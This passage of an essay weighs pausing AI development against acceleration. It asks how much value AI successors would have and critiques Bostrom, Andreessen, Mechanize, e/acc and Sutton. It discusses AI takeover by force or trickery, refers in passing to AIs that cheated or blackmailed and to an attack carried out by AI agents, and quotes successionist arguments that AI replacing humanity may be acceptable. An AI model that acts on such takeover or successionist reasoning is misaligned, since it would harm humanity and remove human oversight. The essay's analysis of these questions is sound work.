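In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström first objects that Bostrom's analysis gives no weight to future generations, even though Bostrom's earlier work helped make the case for protecting an enormous future population. Häggström accepts that Bostrom hasn't joined the successionists. But he complains that the stated restriction to existing people works as a "deniability clause", because politicians may take the conclusions as advice while Bostrom can say that he was only working out what one moral view implies. Häggström holds Bostrom responsible for choosing to publish this analysis now and to leave the analysis of future generations for later.

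Häggström's second objection would apply even if only existing people counted. Bostrom measures how long and how well people live, but people also want other things, including a future for humanity after their own deaths. He thinks the average person wouldn't accept even a 1 percent chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 in exchange for a life of 1,000 years. Häggström considers it paternalistic to reply that people are confused about what they really want, and he also faults Bostrom for saying nothing about their consent.

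Bostrom considers people's concern for each other but expects its effects on launch timing to roughly cancel out. An old woman might accept a later launch for her grandchildren's sake, but they might want an earlier one for hers. That answer works for living relatives but doesn't cover a wish that humanity should continue, because no living person has a matching reason that would offset it.

In discussion with readers, Bostrom said that he doesn't endorse the person-affecting view as the whole truth. He sees it as one part of a more plausible mixture of views, and thinks it is worth working out what each part implies. One critic replied that the person-affecting assumption practically determines the answer, and that Bostrom should have stated it up front and shown how much depends on it. Bostrom asked how it could be more up front than in the title, which contains the words "for Existing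 People". The critic answered that existing people care about the future too, so readers can't tell from the title that the analysis ignores that concern.

They also disagreed about how governments behave. Bostrom said voters and governments usually use an even narrower standard than his, since they care little about foreigners alive today, let alone people in future millennia. The critic countered with plans for storing nuclear waste for hundreds of years. Both can be right, because a government can care much more about present citizens than about future ones and still regard the end of its country as a disaster.

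The charge of hiding the assumption is unfair, since Bostrom states it in the abstract and again before his first model. The complaint about sensitivity is much stronger. Another reader proposed a test in which people would give up a tenth of their life expectancy for the sake of all future generations. In an illustration based on Bostrom's formula, where the risk starts at 50 percent and falls by a tenth each year, this sacrifice would lengthen the wait from 9.4 years to almost 20. Even this modest concern for the future would therefore cut the risk accepted at launch by two-thirds, from about 19 percent to about 6.

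The same reader compared a launch that has a 19 percent chance of killing everyone with one that is certain to kill 19 percent of people and save the rest. The two are equal under Bostrom's life-expectancy formula. Most people would call the second launch mass murder, but it leaves a human population that could have descendants. Anyone who cares at all about what comes after us therefore has a reason to think the first launch is worse, even though one can argue that it is fairer because everyone faces the same odds.

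Other readers asked about ways to live longer without superintelligence. Bostrom agrees that these could change the answer a great deal. If people became confident that age-related decline would slow by 90 percent within five years, he says, launching in 50 years might make sense, since most of them would still be alive. He also agrees that progress in cryonics, which preserves the dead in the hope of reviving them later, would favour a longer wait. But he never estimates how likely any of this is, which is a serious gap because his argument depends on what would kill us without superintelligence.

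### When the long run cancels out

On a pure person-affecting view, the decision depends on how many living people a pause would save and how many would die waiting, not on how valuable AI successors would be.

Most people in this debate also give some weight to the distant future, so they can't argue for acceleration by citing only the deaths a pause would cause. In the earlier example, a ten-year pause lowers the risk of takeover from 10 to 9 percent and causes about 480 million more deaths than it prevents among people alive today. But if successors would be worthless, the pause also raises the expected value of the long-run future by about 1 percent of V. Even on Bostrom's smaller figure of 10²³ people at a time, a tiny share of that future is worth far more than the lives of everyone alive today.

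Parity removes that 1 percent, so the deaths of living people can count against the pause without having to outweigh an astronomical benefit. Barnett's criticism of the astronomical waste argument takes away the long-run benefit of delay, and he can then cite the billion deaths as a reason to hurry. Without that criticism, someone who adds up the welfare of everyone who will ever live would consider a billion deaths far too small a loss to matter.

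Approximate parity isn't enough to remove the long run from the comparison. At s = 0.9, the same pause still gains a thousandth of V, which is worth much more than 480 million lives. One could remove the long run in other ways, for example by discounting it steeply or by believing that nothing we do now predictably affects it. Those positions need their own defence, and the second would also undermine Bostrom's older argument for caution.

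If a future under AI would be exactly as good as a human one, the only long-run loss from a pause is the value forgone while the stars go unused. This loss matters little to the argument about the ten-year pause, because going ahead is also better for people alive today. For Omar's two-year pause, the two considerations conflict. The pause would save about 700 million living people on balance, but it would lose two billionths of a future that he thinks would be just as good under AI. If he counts all lives equally, he should still oppose the pause, because two billionths of that future contains vastly more lives than the Earth does now. But he would be miscalculating if he opposed it for the sake of people alive today.

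## Do arguments for acceleration leave the value of successors unstated?

Omar opposes the two-year pause because he thinks a future under AI would be as good as ours, and he says so. Published arguments for faster AI rarely include an estimate of s, so readers have to work out whether each argument depends on one.

They can do this by setting s to zero, which means assuming that any future under AI successors would be worthless, and checking whether the conclusion still follows from the author's other claims. This amounts to checking whether Ruth could accept the argument without changing her mind about successors. She could accept "AI will soon cure cancer, so we shouldn't delay it", provided she also believed that takeover was unlikely. But "AI will fill the galaxy with intelligence, so we shouldn't delay it" gives her no reason to hurry, because she thinks a galaxy run by AIs would be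 worth nothing, however intelligent they were.

The formula for the net gain from a pause shows which other claims could support speed. If s is zero, a pause gains roughly Δ, the drop in the risk of takeover, minus whatever people lose by waiting. An advocate of speed then has to argue that Δ is small or that the loss is large. Δ is small if takeover was unlikely anyway, or if competition between companies and countries would defeat any pause. The loss is large if AI would soon save or transform the lives of people alive today, as Bostrom argues in his paper on timing. Without any of these claims, the case for speed depends on successors being valuable.

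An argument can pass the test and still be wrong about medicine or risk. If it fails, its conclusion may still be true, but its author should give a reason to value successors. The author's private beliefs don't matter here, since someone who believes in parity can publish an argument that doesn't depend on it.

### Cures, wages and servants

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen (2023), in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, writes that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives", and calls the resulting deaths "a form of murder". He thinks the combination of technology and markets may be "the most pro-human thing there is", and adds, "All the machines work for us." He hopes for a human population of 50 billion or more, some of it on other planets. Ruth could accept all of this, because every benefit goes to people.

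Andreessen does need the risk of takeover to be low, and he never estimates it. He mentions "existential risk" only in a list of names for what he calls a "demoralization campaign" against technology. But if deaths from delay count as murder, deaths from haste should count too. On the figures used earlier for people alive today, a year's delay loses at most about 62 million lives, while each percentage point of takeover risk amounts to 82 million expected deaths. By his own standard, then, a one-year pause that removed a single percentage point of risk would be worth it. (This is an illustration.)

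The company Mechanize builds training environments and data meant to help AI automate the whole economy. Its essays mostly don't rely on the claim that unaligned AIs may be about as valuable as aligned ones, although Matthew Barnett, one of its founders, argues for that claim elsewhere.

Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) argue in *The future of AI is already written* that nobody can prevent full automation. They point out that inventors often reach the same idea independently. Charles Martin Hall and Paul Héroult both discovered the same way of smelting aluminium in 1886, and the lawyers of two rival telephone inventors filed papers on the same day. They also argue that a country that rejects AI will fall far behind, so someone will build it. In their view, automation would also be good, chiefly because it could bring cures that extend the lives of "billions of people alive today".

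A rebuttal from the Cosmos Institute argues that people have steered technology before, and that claims of inevitability excuse those who speed up harmful technologies. But even if the Mechanize founders are right, inevitability is a weak objection to a pause, because they concede that "delaying or regulating" a powerful technology may be possible and deny only that humanity can give it up altogether. Their case for hurrying therefore rests on the cures and the wealth, and Ruth could accept that case.

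*Life after work* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025) describes how people would live after automation. It predicts that wages will collapse, perhaps below what a person needs to survive, while nearly everyone gets richer through investments, pensions and welfare payments. Andreessen expects technology to push wages up, so the two arguments for acceleration contradict each other about how people would benefit. *Life after work* describes future humans as "a tiny elite, supported by a vast AI workforce", and compares them to Qatar's citizens, who receive generous state benefits in a country where migrants make up about 94 percent of the workforce.

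This argument works at s = 0 because humans stay in charge. It would be harder to make if AI welfare counted. Barnett expects AIs to feel pleasure and pain, and in this future trillions of them would work as servants. Their welfare could easily make up most of the welfare in that society, yet the essay contains no estimate of it.

It also assumes that the servants won't take over. The founders defend that assumption in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu 2025), a reply to Yudkowsky and Soares's book. They argue that the book contains almost no evidence that present training methods produce alien motives, and that its examples of AIs that cheated, blackmailed or praised Hitler show very human bad behaviour. They also reject the idea that developers will get only one chance to make a powerful AI safe. They expect many AIs about as hard to shut down as Microsoft to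 come after those that can't resist their developers and before any that can defeat humanity, which would give people time to notice and fix problems.

All of that is about p, so it gives Ruth no reason to revise her view of successors. She might doubt it on other grounds. The essay appeared about eight months before OpenAI's agents carried out the attack that Amodei describes. That attack wasn't a plot to kill everyone, but it suggests that some failures will be serious before anyone fixes them.

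The founders' one claim about value is that anyone who would accept superintelligent humans should agree that "creating superintelligent AIs would be acceptable if those AIs are morally similar to humans". Moral similarity to humans is a demanding condition, and their main argument would be just as strong without this claim.

### The will of the universe

Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, is an online movement that wants technology to advance as fast as possible. Two of its founders, writing under the pseudonyms Beff Jezos and bayeslord, set out its principles in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* (2022). They start from a theory in physics that matter tends to arrange itself to capture and use more energy. They treat life, intelligence and capitalism as products of this tendency, and want people to follow what they call the "will of the universe" towards larger and smarter civilisations.

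Effective accelerationists state their view of successors openly. The movement has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate for intelligence and life", and Beff Jezos calls himself a post-humanist. They argue that consciousness will have to move out of biological bodies to spread among the stars, and that building the technology for this is one of the best ways to help civilisation grow. The argument fails the test because that project is worthless if successors are worthless.

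Their reasons for the premise are much weaker than Barnett's or Shiller's. A reader of the *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* imagined a doctor who declines to treat your mother's cancer because the universe wants the nutrients in her body for younger living things. The doctor may be right about the nutrients, but that is no reason to let her die. Similarly, matter's tendency to use up energy doesn't show that using up energy is good.

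The founders also say we needn't worry about intelligent "zombies", meaning machines that feel nothing, because conscious minds would outcompete them. If true, this would remove one of the main reasons for setting s near zero, though the conscious machines might still live miserably. But the founders offer no evidence for the claim and don't explain how feeling would help a machine compete.

The founders also argue against regulation, in a way Ruth could partly accept. They say governments work from crude models of an economy too complicated to control, while markets try many things at once and adapt. In support, they cite the biologist Ronald Fisher's theorem that a population's average fitness rises faster when fitness varies more among its members. But fitness here means success at surviving and multiplying, so an AI that displaced humanity and spread across the galaxy would be extremely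 fit. For Ruth, more variety therefore also means more chances of producing the kind of AI she fears.

Richard Sutton, the computer scientist who compares AIs to children, argues that AIs or AI-enhanced humans will inevitably succeed humanity. He gives four reasons in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel: no government speaks for all of humanity, researchers will work out how intelligence works, they won't stop at the human level, and the most intelligent beings will eventually gain the most power. He grants that some possible outcomes are bad.

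Ruth could accept all of these steps and still be horrified. If s is zero, inevitability is a reason to wait, because each year of a pause adds a year to the time humanity has left. Only the benefits AI would bring people in the meantime could count against waiting.

Sutton arrives at a different attitude by taking "the point of view of the universe". He describes four stages, in which dust formed stars, stars made planets, planets gave rise to life, and life is now designing new intelligences. He thinks we should be proud of this. In the abstract of his February 2026 talk *The future of AI*, Sutton (2026) calls AI the "inevitable next big step in the development of the universe" and recommends "courage, pride, and a sense of adventure".

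Being proud of a successor requires thinking it is worth having. Sutton gives some reasons to think so, such as the scientific achievement of understanding intelligence and the chance to improve minds by design. He also told Patel that he considers humanity's situation "pretty bad", which would lower the value of a human-directed future and so raise s. Patel answered that Russians under the tsar had good reason to want change, but should still have asked what kind of change before supporting a revolution.

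The table sorts these texts by their main reason for speed, or in Sutton's case for welcoming what comes.

| Text | Main reason | Does it still hold if s = 0? |
|---|---|---|
| Andreessen | Benefits to people | Yes, if takeover is unlikely |
| Barnett and colleagues, *The future of AI is already written* | Inevitability and benefits to living people | Yes, if takeover is unlikely |
| Barnett and colleagues, *Life after work* | Benefits to people | Yes, if humans keep control |
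| Barnett and colleagues, *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* | Low probability of takeover | Yes |
| *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* | Value of successors, stated openly | No, apart from some of the case against regulation |
| Sutton's interview with Patel | Inevitability, then the value of successors | The forecast does, but the pride does not |

### Words that cover humans and AIs alike

The premise that AI successors would be valuable can enter an argument unstated, through words such as "civilisation", "intelligence" and "life". In *twitter spaces bayeslord v. pmarca* (2023), a Twitter conversation transcribed on diyhpl.us, Beff Jezos complains that people who want to control technology hold back "the advancement of civilization". Most listeners favour advancing civilisation, and picture better hospitals and richer cities with people in them. But the word also covers a civilisation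 of AIs after the last human has died, which listeners who agreed with hospitals in mind haven't endorsed.

It helps to replace a word such as "life" or "intelligence", first with "human beings" and then with "the AIs that replaced human beings", and see whether the sentence is still convincing. When Andreessen says that technology should "advance life both on Earth and in the stars", "life" means human life, or at least includes it, because the statement follows his hope for billions more people and the settlement of other planets. The e/acc principles' aim of increasing "the amount of intelligence in the universe" does depend on the second replacement, because the principles say that staying attached to the human form would get in the way.

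"Intelligence" causes a further problem because it isn't a measure of welfare. A universe can contain more of it without containing anything good.

Describing AIs as family can have the same effect. Sutton told Patel that we can choose to see AIs as our offspring and celebrate their achievements, or decide that they aren't us and be horrified. Patel pointed out that the Nazis were human, and that we would be alarmed to learn that the next generation would be Nazis. We can choose to call AIs our children, but that wouldn't tell us how they will behave or whether their lives will go well.

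"Succession" can refer to very different events. In *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, Jan Kulveit accuses successionists of defending, when challenged, the modest claim that some form of succession may happen one day and could even be desirable. He says they then rely on the bolder claim that the "forms of succession likely to happen if we don't prevent them are good". Shiller's argument for carefully designed artificial descendants, for example, supports only the modest claim.

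### From "unlikely" to "not so bad"

The premise can also appear late in an argument. Someone says that takeover is very unlikely, a critic produces evidence that it isn't, and the first person replies that AIs would make decent successors anyway. It is legitimate to hold both views, and *You Better Mechanize*, a critical review, attributes something like both to Mechanize's founders, describing them as expecting the problems to be "remarkably easy" and as "not minding outcomes I very much mind". The argument is incomplete, though, if the claim about value is used as a fallback and never defended.

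The fallback is also weakest after a takeover, which is when someone would need it. People often base both views on the hope that training on human writing will give AIs roughly human values, and a takeover would be evidence against that.

Suppose someone is 90 percent confident that training gives AIs decent values. If it does, the chance of takeover is 2 percent and s is 0.9. If it doesn't, the chance of takeover is 50 percent and s is 0.1. This person's average estimate of s is 0.82. But AIs with decent values contribute only 1.8 percentage points of the total takeover risk, while AIs without them contribute 5. Averaged over the cases in which AIs do take over, s is about 0.31, which is the figure to use when estimating how much a takeover would destroy.

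Sutton's statements show how hard it can be to tell which claim someone is making. In September 2025 he told a conference that "fear of AI is exaggerated", according to the Shanghai government's *AI fear exaggerated* (2025). He argues elsewhere that succession is inevitable, so he can't mean that AIs are unlikely to replace us. He may expect the successors to be enhanced humans, or expect the change to be voluntary, which he told Patel was very important. Or he may think that AI successors would be good, and each of these claims would need different evidence.

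### Why the idea spreads

In *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, Kulveit mainly explains why people find succession appealing, whether or not they are right. He describes several sources of discomfort besides the tension of building something one fears. People who expect AI to surpass them may grieve the loss of their usefulness. The thought of catastrophe is dreadful, and people don't want to be on the losing side of history. Technology has made life better for centuries, so the thought that AI might not is unsettling.

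Kulveit argues that people keep recombining old ideas until some combination relieves the discomfort, and that combination then spreads. In a successful version, AI developers are heroes and the future will be good. It draws on familiar ideas, including humanity's cruelty, the fight against prejudice, pride in one's children and belief in progress. He thinks chatbots may help spread milder versions, since people tend to protect and support a chatbot that claims to be conscious.

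This is plausible, but he gives no survey or experiment to support it. One reader doubted that most successionists feel the discomfort, and thought they simply assume that progress is good and never seriously consider the downside.

Another reader objected that it is bad form to psychoanalyse opponents before answering their arguments, and thought a very similar essay could be written about people who worry about AI safety. Sutton had already offered a short version of one when he said that organisations and people who benefit from the fear of AI had stoked it. If a belief's convenience showed that it was false, this would count against both sides.

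Kulveit replied that he has similar concerns about how beliefs in AI doom spread, and has notes for an essay on them. He had used a single example because readers get lost when he explains the theory in the abstract, though he accepted that he could have used several. He added that explaining how an ideology spreads tends to weaken it "almost no matter what the ideology is". This helps his critic more than it helps him, because if such explanations weaken true and false beliefs alike, a reader who finds successionism less attractive afterwards has learned nothing about whether it is true.

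The essay begins with a warning that it won't examine whether successionist ideas are true. Kulveit believes they are false and dangerous, and he gives his reasons in an appendix, where readers can judge them separately from the psychology.

### Setting s to one

Barnett complains that the case for delay favours the human species, which amounts to making the same charge against the other side, that advocates of a pause assume s = 0 without saying so. One can test this charge by setting s to 1 and asking whether Omar could accept the argument for a pause. The pause would then have to be worthwhile for some reason other than the long-run value of avoiding takeover, such as saving people alive today, respecting their rights, or improving how humans would govern.

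The dollar calculation in *Pausing AI is positive expected value* fails this test because it favors waiting only if s is below about 0.95. The post does at least give a figure for the bad outcome, so readers can see it and object.

Yudkowsky and Soares predict in their book that superintelligence would kill everyone, so a reader who cares only about people alive today can support the treaty they propose without any view on successors. For that reader to support it, the probability of death has to be very high, because the treaty might outlast those people. On Bostrom's simple model, existing people should prefer never building superintelligence only if the risk is above about 97 percent, which Yudkowsky and Soares believe it is.

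Omar also counts future lives, and at exact parity (s = 1) he would reject the treaty even if he were certain that everyone now alive would die without it. A fifty-year delay would lose up to fifty billionths of the long-run future. Even on Bostrom's smaller estimate of 10²³ people at a time, that is about 5 × 10²² lives, compared with 8.2 billion people alive today. These figures are illustrative. So someone who adds up all welfare equally can support the treaty only if s is below 1 or if the treaty would improve the future in some other way.

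The book does give a reason for thinking so. In a passage that Barnett and colleagues quote, Yudkowsky and Soares write that a mature AI's preferences are "vanishingly unlikely to be aligned with our own". Yudkowsky had earlier given another reason, arguing that the loss of one human value could ruin the future. Barnett disputes both claims, but it would be unfair to call the premise hidden.

Other people's summaries of the book can hide the question of whether AI successors have value. The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* describes the book as predicting "the end of life on Earth". That wording excludes AIs from "life" without explanation, just as talk of "advancing civilisation" can include them. Most readers already think a world without people would be terrible, so they are unlikely to notice the exclusion, but it assumes an answer for anyone still deciding whether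 successors count.

In *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear*, Jack Clark (2025), a co-founder of Anthropic, recalls being asked whether his fear of AI depends on the systems being sentient. He answered that this is "not load-bearing at all". He is afraid because something complicated is happening inside these systems that nobody can fully explain or predict. His answer makes sense if he fears for people alive today, since a machine doesn't need to be sentient to kill someone. But if he also fears losing the long-run future, sentience should matter to him a great deal, because it could decide whether that future is worth anything.

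Some of the reasons in Kulveit's appendix would still apply at s = 1. He argues that most people want their children to inherit the future, and that AIs would probably replace us by force or trickery. Omar could oppose a takeover for these reasons even if it left total welfare unchanged. Kulveit also warns that we understand consciousness and value so poorly that replacing humanity might destroy things we can't yet describe. Omar would have to dismiss that warning if he were certain of parity, but if he has any doubt, it is a reason to lower his estimate of s.

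## How should uncertainty about the value of successors enter the decision?

Hardly anyone can be as sure about s as Ruth or Omar. Nadia, who is considering the same two-year pause, thinks there is a 40 percent chance that a future run by AI successors would be worthless. She gives a 30 percent chance that it would be half as good as a human-directed one, 20 percent that it would be equally good, and 10 percent that it would be twice as good. (Her figures, and the calculations that use them, are illustrations.)

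The standard approach is to use the expected value, which is the sum of each possible value multiplied by its probability. Nadia's expected s is 0.4 × 0 + 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 1 + 0.1 × 2, or 0.55. Because the net gain from a pause is linear in s, she can put this average into the formula as if she were certain of it. Lowering the risk of takeover is then worth 45 percent of what it is worth to Ruth, which still easily justifies the two-year pause.

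Suppose Nadia changes only her best case, and thinks there is a 10 percent chance that the successors' future would be ten times as good as ours. Her average rises to 1.35, so she concludes that lowering the risk of takeover does harm, even though she still thinks there is a 70 percent chance that successors would be worth half as much as us or less. Suppose she then moves 10 percentage points of probability from "worthless" to a future of terrible suffering, with an s of −10. Her average falls to 0.35, and the pause looks better than it did at the start.

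Unlikely extremes have this much influence because an average depends on the size of each value as well as its probability. A 1 percent chance of an s of 100 adds as much to the average as certainty of parity would. With Nadia's original probabilities, the calculation comes out against the pause once her best case exceeds 6.5. If her best case is 10, a 3.5 percent chance of the terrible future is enough to make the calculation favor the pause again. Nobody has evidence that could distinguish a 3 percent chance of such a future from a 4 percent chance.

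At least s has an upper limit, because successors can't do better than the best possible future. If humans would achieve half of the value possible, s can't exceed 2. An s of 10 implies that humans would achieve at most a tenth of that value. MacAskill's low expectations of human futures make that believable, but then much of the successors' advantage comes from our failure, and we could also gain that value by governing ourselves better.

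Averages can also mislead someone who is unsure what makes a future valuable. If Nadia thinks s is equally likely to be 10 or one-tenth, her average is 5.05, so successors seem about five times as valuable as humans. But if she measures the human-directed future as a multiple of the successors' future, that ratio is also equally likely to be 10 or one-tenth, so humans seem about five times as valuable as successors. The calculations give different answers because the first holds the value of the human-directed future fixed and the second holds the value of the successors' future fixed. She can avoid the problem by estimating the total value of both futures in each case if her doubts are about facts, but it is much less clear what to hold fixed if they are about which moral theory is right.

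### Does ignorance leave the decision to people alive today?

Barnett regards our ignorance about successors as symmetric and suspends judgement about the long run. He adds that if AIs would have better values than ours, delay could entrench our worse values. He focuses instead on people alive today, and finds the case for acceleration fairly strong for them, given adequate safety measures. In *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, he writes that a significant delay seems clearly beneficial from only one of the three moral perspectives he considers, and that perspective isn't total utilitarianism.

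The claim that our ignorance is symmetric might mean that the average s is exactly 1. The decision could then depend on the lives of people alive today. But even an average of 0.99 would restore a long-run gain large enough to outweigh those lives, and someone who knows almost nothing about s can't tell 0.99 from 1.

It might instead mean that the evidence doesn't support any single average. Some philosophers think that a person with very little evidence should have a range of probabilities, known as imprecise credences. Nadia might find that every average from 0.5 to 1.5 fits what she knows. At 0.5, lowering the risk by one percentage point gains 0.005V, and at 1.5 it loses 0.005V. Under a common rule, one option is better than another only if it is better at every point in the range. Judged by the long run alone, then, neither pausing nor not pausing is better.

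In *Moral Uncertainty*, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) mostly assume that people have precise credences. They accept that imprecise credences would require a different decision rule, and say that this rule should be the same for moral and factual questions.

Imprecise credences fit Barnett's talk of suspending judgement much better than an average of exactly 1, but they make it harder for benefits to people alive today to settle the question. *Moral Uncertainty* gives the example of someone who could become either an excellent clarinettist or an excellent philosopher. On some views neither career is better, and they aren't equal either. If they were equal, a slightly higher salary for clarinettists would decide the matter, but it doesn't seem to. Similarly, going ahead would save 480 million living people, but the long-run part of the sum could be anything from a gain of 0.005V to a loss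 of 0.005V. The total could therefore still be positive or negative, so a total utilitarian with this range has no verdict for or against pausing.

Barnett avoids this result because he isn't only a total utilitarian. He also gives substantial weight to the interests of people alive today, as a separate moral consideration, and he says his reasoning doesn't apply to someone who gives them almost none. His conclusion therefore depends on how we should combine conflicting moral perspectives and on how little we know about AIs.

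Barnett also objects to pausing when the evidence only slightly favours it, as with a 51 percent chance that delay is better. He says that people who reasoned this way about everything would keep changing strategy on the basis of fragile analysis. Suppose there is a 51 percent chance that s is 0 and a 49 percent chance that it is 2. The average is 0.98, so lowering the risk by one percentage point gains 0.0002V, and expected value favours the pause. Barnett is right that a government that kept stopping and starting AI development could lose most of the benefit of either policy. But a decision to go ahead on a thin margin is just as fragile, and nobody can reverse a takeover if the estimate later changes.

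One reader drew the opposite conclusion from the same uncertainty, arguing that because the eventual value of AIs could be very high or very low, even a small reduction in the chance of disaster far outweighs a few years of delay. But large stakes increase the possible loss as much as the possible gain, so if Nadia's average is 1.35, making takeover less likely is an enormous loss.

The reader's argument works much better for a pause that makes bad successors less likely. In the version of Nadia's beliefs that includes a 10 percent chance that s is −10, the average s would rise by 0.1 if research during a ten-year pause cut that chance to 9 percent and the other percentage point became worthless futures. With a 10 percent chance of takeover, this gains 0.01V, as much as Ruth gains when the risk of takeover falls by one percentage point. Even someone who expects successors to be better than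 us on average should want this. Barnett could answer that moving quickly might likewise prevent a future shaped by bad human values, but that would be a benefit only if the AIs' values were better, which he says we don't know.

### Finding out before handing over

If Nadia's average is 1.35 and she has to choose between giving AIs control today and never doing so, she should give them control. But she could also keep control for now, find out what successors would be like, and then decide. The benefit of keeping a choice open until more is known is called option value.

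Suppose that waiting would reveal s exactly. In 90 percent of cases, successors would turn out to be no better than us, so we would keep control and get a future worth 1. In the other 10 percent, we would hand over control and get a future worth 10. The average is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 10 = 1.9, compared with 1.35 for handing over immediately, so even a successionist would gain by waiting.

| Nadia's beliefs | Hand over now | Never hand over | Learn s, then choose |
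|---|---|---|---|
| Best case is 2 | 0.55 | 1 | 1.1 |
| Best case is 10 | 1.35 | 1 | 1.9 |
| Best case is 10, worst case is −10 | 0.35 | 1 | 1.9 |

Learning s is worth most in the bottom row, where it yields 0.9 more than the better of the other two options. Extreme possibilities make the average unreliable, but they also increase the value of finding out which possibility is true.

This argument depends on the risk that a handover can't be reversed. If humans keep control, they can still hand it over in fifty years, but AIs that have taken control might never give it back. If Nadia could cancel the handover as soon as it went wrong, she could learn about successors by trying them out.

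With a best case of 10, Nadia could lose up to 29 percent of the future's value while waiting, and waiting would still be the better choice. If each year of delay loses only Bostrom's billionth of that value, she could wait about 290 million years. If humanity faces a 0.1 percent chance of extinction each year, she could wait about 340 years. If she discounts the future at 1 percent a year, she could wait only about 34 years.

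MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord apply the same method to moral questions. In one example, a foundation has $10 million to give either to malaria prevention or to campaigns for keeping hens out of cages. The head of the foundation is 99 percent sure that better conditions for hens have no value, but thinks there is a 1 percent chance that they are worth a hundredth of a year of healthy human life per hen. Given those beliefs, malaria prevention is worth 100,000 healthy years and the hen campaigns have an expected value of 38,000, so she should choose malaria prevention. But if the unlikely view is right, the campaigns are worth 3.8 million. They calculate that she should be willing to pay up to $3.7 million to learn which view is right before deciding, although the answer would almost certainly not change her decision.

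Nobody will learn s with certainty, but imperfect evidence can still justify waiting. Suppose research into whether Nadia's best case is true gives the right answer 80 percent of the time. If humans hand over only when the answer is yes, the average value is 1.61, still well above 1.35. Waiting is worthwhile if the research is right more than about 62 percent of the time.

Information has option value only if someone would act on it. If humans would refuse to hand over control even after learning that successors were ten times as good, waiting leads to a future worth 1, and Nadia should prefer the 1.35. Barnett's doubts about whether humans would use the choice well are therefore a serious objection to this argument. They matter less if Nadia's best case is only 2, because never handing over is then almost as good as learning first.

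### A pause that never ends

A pause might also destroy the option it was supposed to protect. Suppose a temporary ban becomes permanent, and humanity never builds the technology it needs to settle the galaxies or create digital minds. If that leaves a future worth only 0.1, and the chance of such a ban is b, then waiting is worth:

*1.9(1 − b) + 0.1b*

This is more than the 1.35 from handing over now only while b is below about 31 percent.

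The limit is lower if we might learn nothing from the pause. If there is only a 50 percent chance of learning s, and Nadia would hand over at the end even if s were still unknown, waiting is better only if the chance of a permanent ban is below about 18 percent. If the chance of learning s is 20 percent, the limit is about 8 percent.

Some past bans were short and others lasted. Scientists soon lifted their voluntary 1974 moratorium on recombinant DNA research, which combines genes from different organisms. Germany's moratorium on nuclear power after the 2011 Fukushima accident was supposed to last three months, but it became part of a plan to close all the country's nuclear plants. Barnett fears that an AI pause would resemble the German case. A dangerous AI might hide its intentions, so developers might never be able to prove that a system was safe. Governments might also be afraid to end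 a long pause because doing so could cause a sudden burst of progress, which Bostrom worries about too.

In 2023 he estimated a 10 to 50 percent chance that society would restrict advanced AI for more than ten years with no fixed end date. He included bans that would eventually end, so this isn't an estimate of b. On Bostrom's figures, a ban that ends after 200 years loses almost nothing through delay. The larger danger is that something else kills everyone before the ban ends. At a 0.1 percent risk of extinction each year, the chance of that happening within 200 years is about 18 percent.

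However, the 31 percent limit is far too high for most real pauses, because it is based on comparing waiting with a guaranteed handover. Going ahead with AI creates only a chance of takeover, and if humans keep control, they can still learn about successors.

If humans who keep control will eventually learn s and act on it, their future is worth 1.9V to Nadia, while a takeover leaves her with the average of 1.35V. The ten-year pause, which lowers the risk of takeover from 10 to 9 percent, then gains one percent of the difference, or 0.0055V. A permanent ban would lose about 1.75V, so the pause is worthwhile for her only if the chance that it becomes permanent is below about 0.3 percent.

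The chance that a pause becomes permanent matters to Ruth as well. She values a human-directed future at 1 and the successors' future at 0. If she values a future under a permanent ban at 0.1, she should support the ten-year pause only if the chance of permanence is below about 1.2 percent. For the two-year pause that cuts the risk from 20 to 10 percent, her limit is 12.5 percent and Nadia's is about 3 percent.

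These limits rise if humans could flourish for billions of years without superintelligence. If Ruth valued the future under a permanent ban at 1, she would have no reason to fear that a pause would become permanent. But a reliable way of ending a pause matters a great deal to anyone who expects most of the future's value to come from technologies that a ban would prevent. An expiry date or a body with the power to lift the ban would help, though a ban that expires automatically could end before anyone has made AI safe.

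### Doubts about morality

Some of Nadia's uncertainty is about facts, such as whether AIs will feel anything, and some may be about moral theory, such as whether feeling is what makes a life valuable. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord argue that we should treat both kinds the same way. They imagine Sophie, who is sure it is wrong to eat a person but unsure whether a chicken counts as one. She can't tell whether she lacks a fact about what chickens experience or a moral truth about what makes something a person. They say it would be bizarre if she had to find out which she lacked before deciding whether to eat chicken. Someone unsure whether AIs matter morally could easily be in the same position.

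MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord defend assigning probabilities to moral claims against the objection that moral truths, if there are any, don't have probabilities. They give the example of a bet that pays $1 if the thousandth digit of π is a 7. That digit is already settled, but someone who hasn't calculated it should still be willing to pay about 10 cents for the bet.

A single example will show how methods for handling moral uncertainty can disagree. Suppose the risk of takeover is 10 percent if development goes ahead, 9 percent after a two-year pause, and 8.5 percent after a ten-year pause. As before, a takeover kills everyone, while successful AI ends all other deaths. A minister has 45 percent credence in a person-affecting view, 35 percent in the total view with Nadia's original average of 0.55, and 20 percent in a view based on rights. The rights-based view forbids launching AI without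 first taking time to reduce the danger, and it permits either pause. (This case is an illustration.)

| Option | Person-affecting view (45%) | Total view (35%) | Rights-based view (20%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go ahead | Best | Worst | Forbidden |
| Two-year pause | About 31 million more deaths | Gains 0.0045V | Permitted |
| Ten-year pause | About 444 million more deaths | Gains 0.00675V | Permitted |

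The simplest method, called My Favourite Theory, is to follow whichever theory seems most likely to be right. Here that is the person-affecting view, so the minister should go ahead. This method is easy to apply and doesn't require any comparison between theories. But it ignores how much is at stake on the other views. It would still favour going ahead if the minister had 54 percent credence in theories on which doing so is a monstrous crime, as long as no single one of them had more than 45 percent.

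The answer can also depend on how one counts theories. The minister might notice that the person-affecting view comes in two versions, one that treats everyone's years of life equally and one that gives extra weight to people who are badly off. If each version gets 22.5 percent, the total view becomes the most probable theory, and the recommendation changes to a ten-year pause even though the minister's moral beliefs and the facts about AI are the same.

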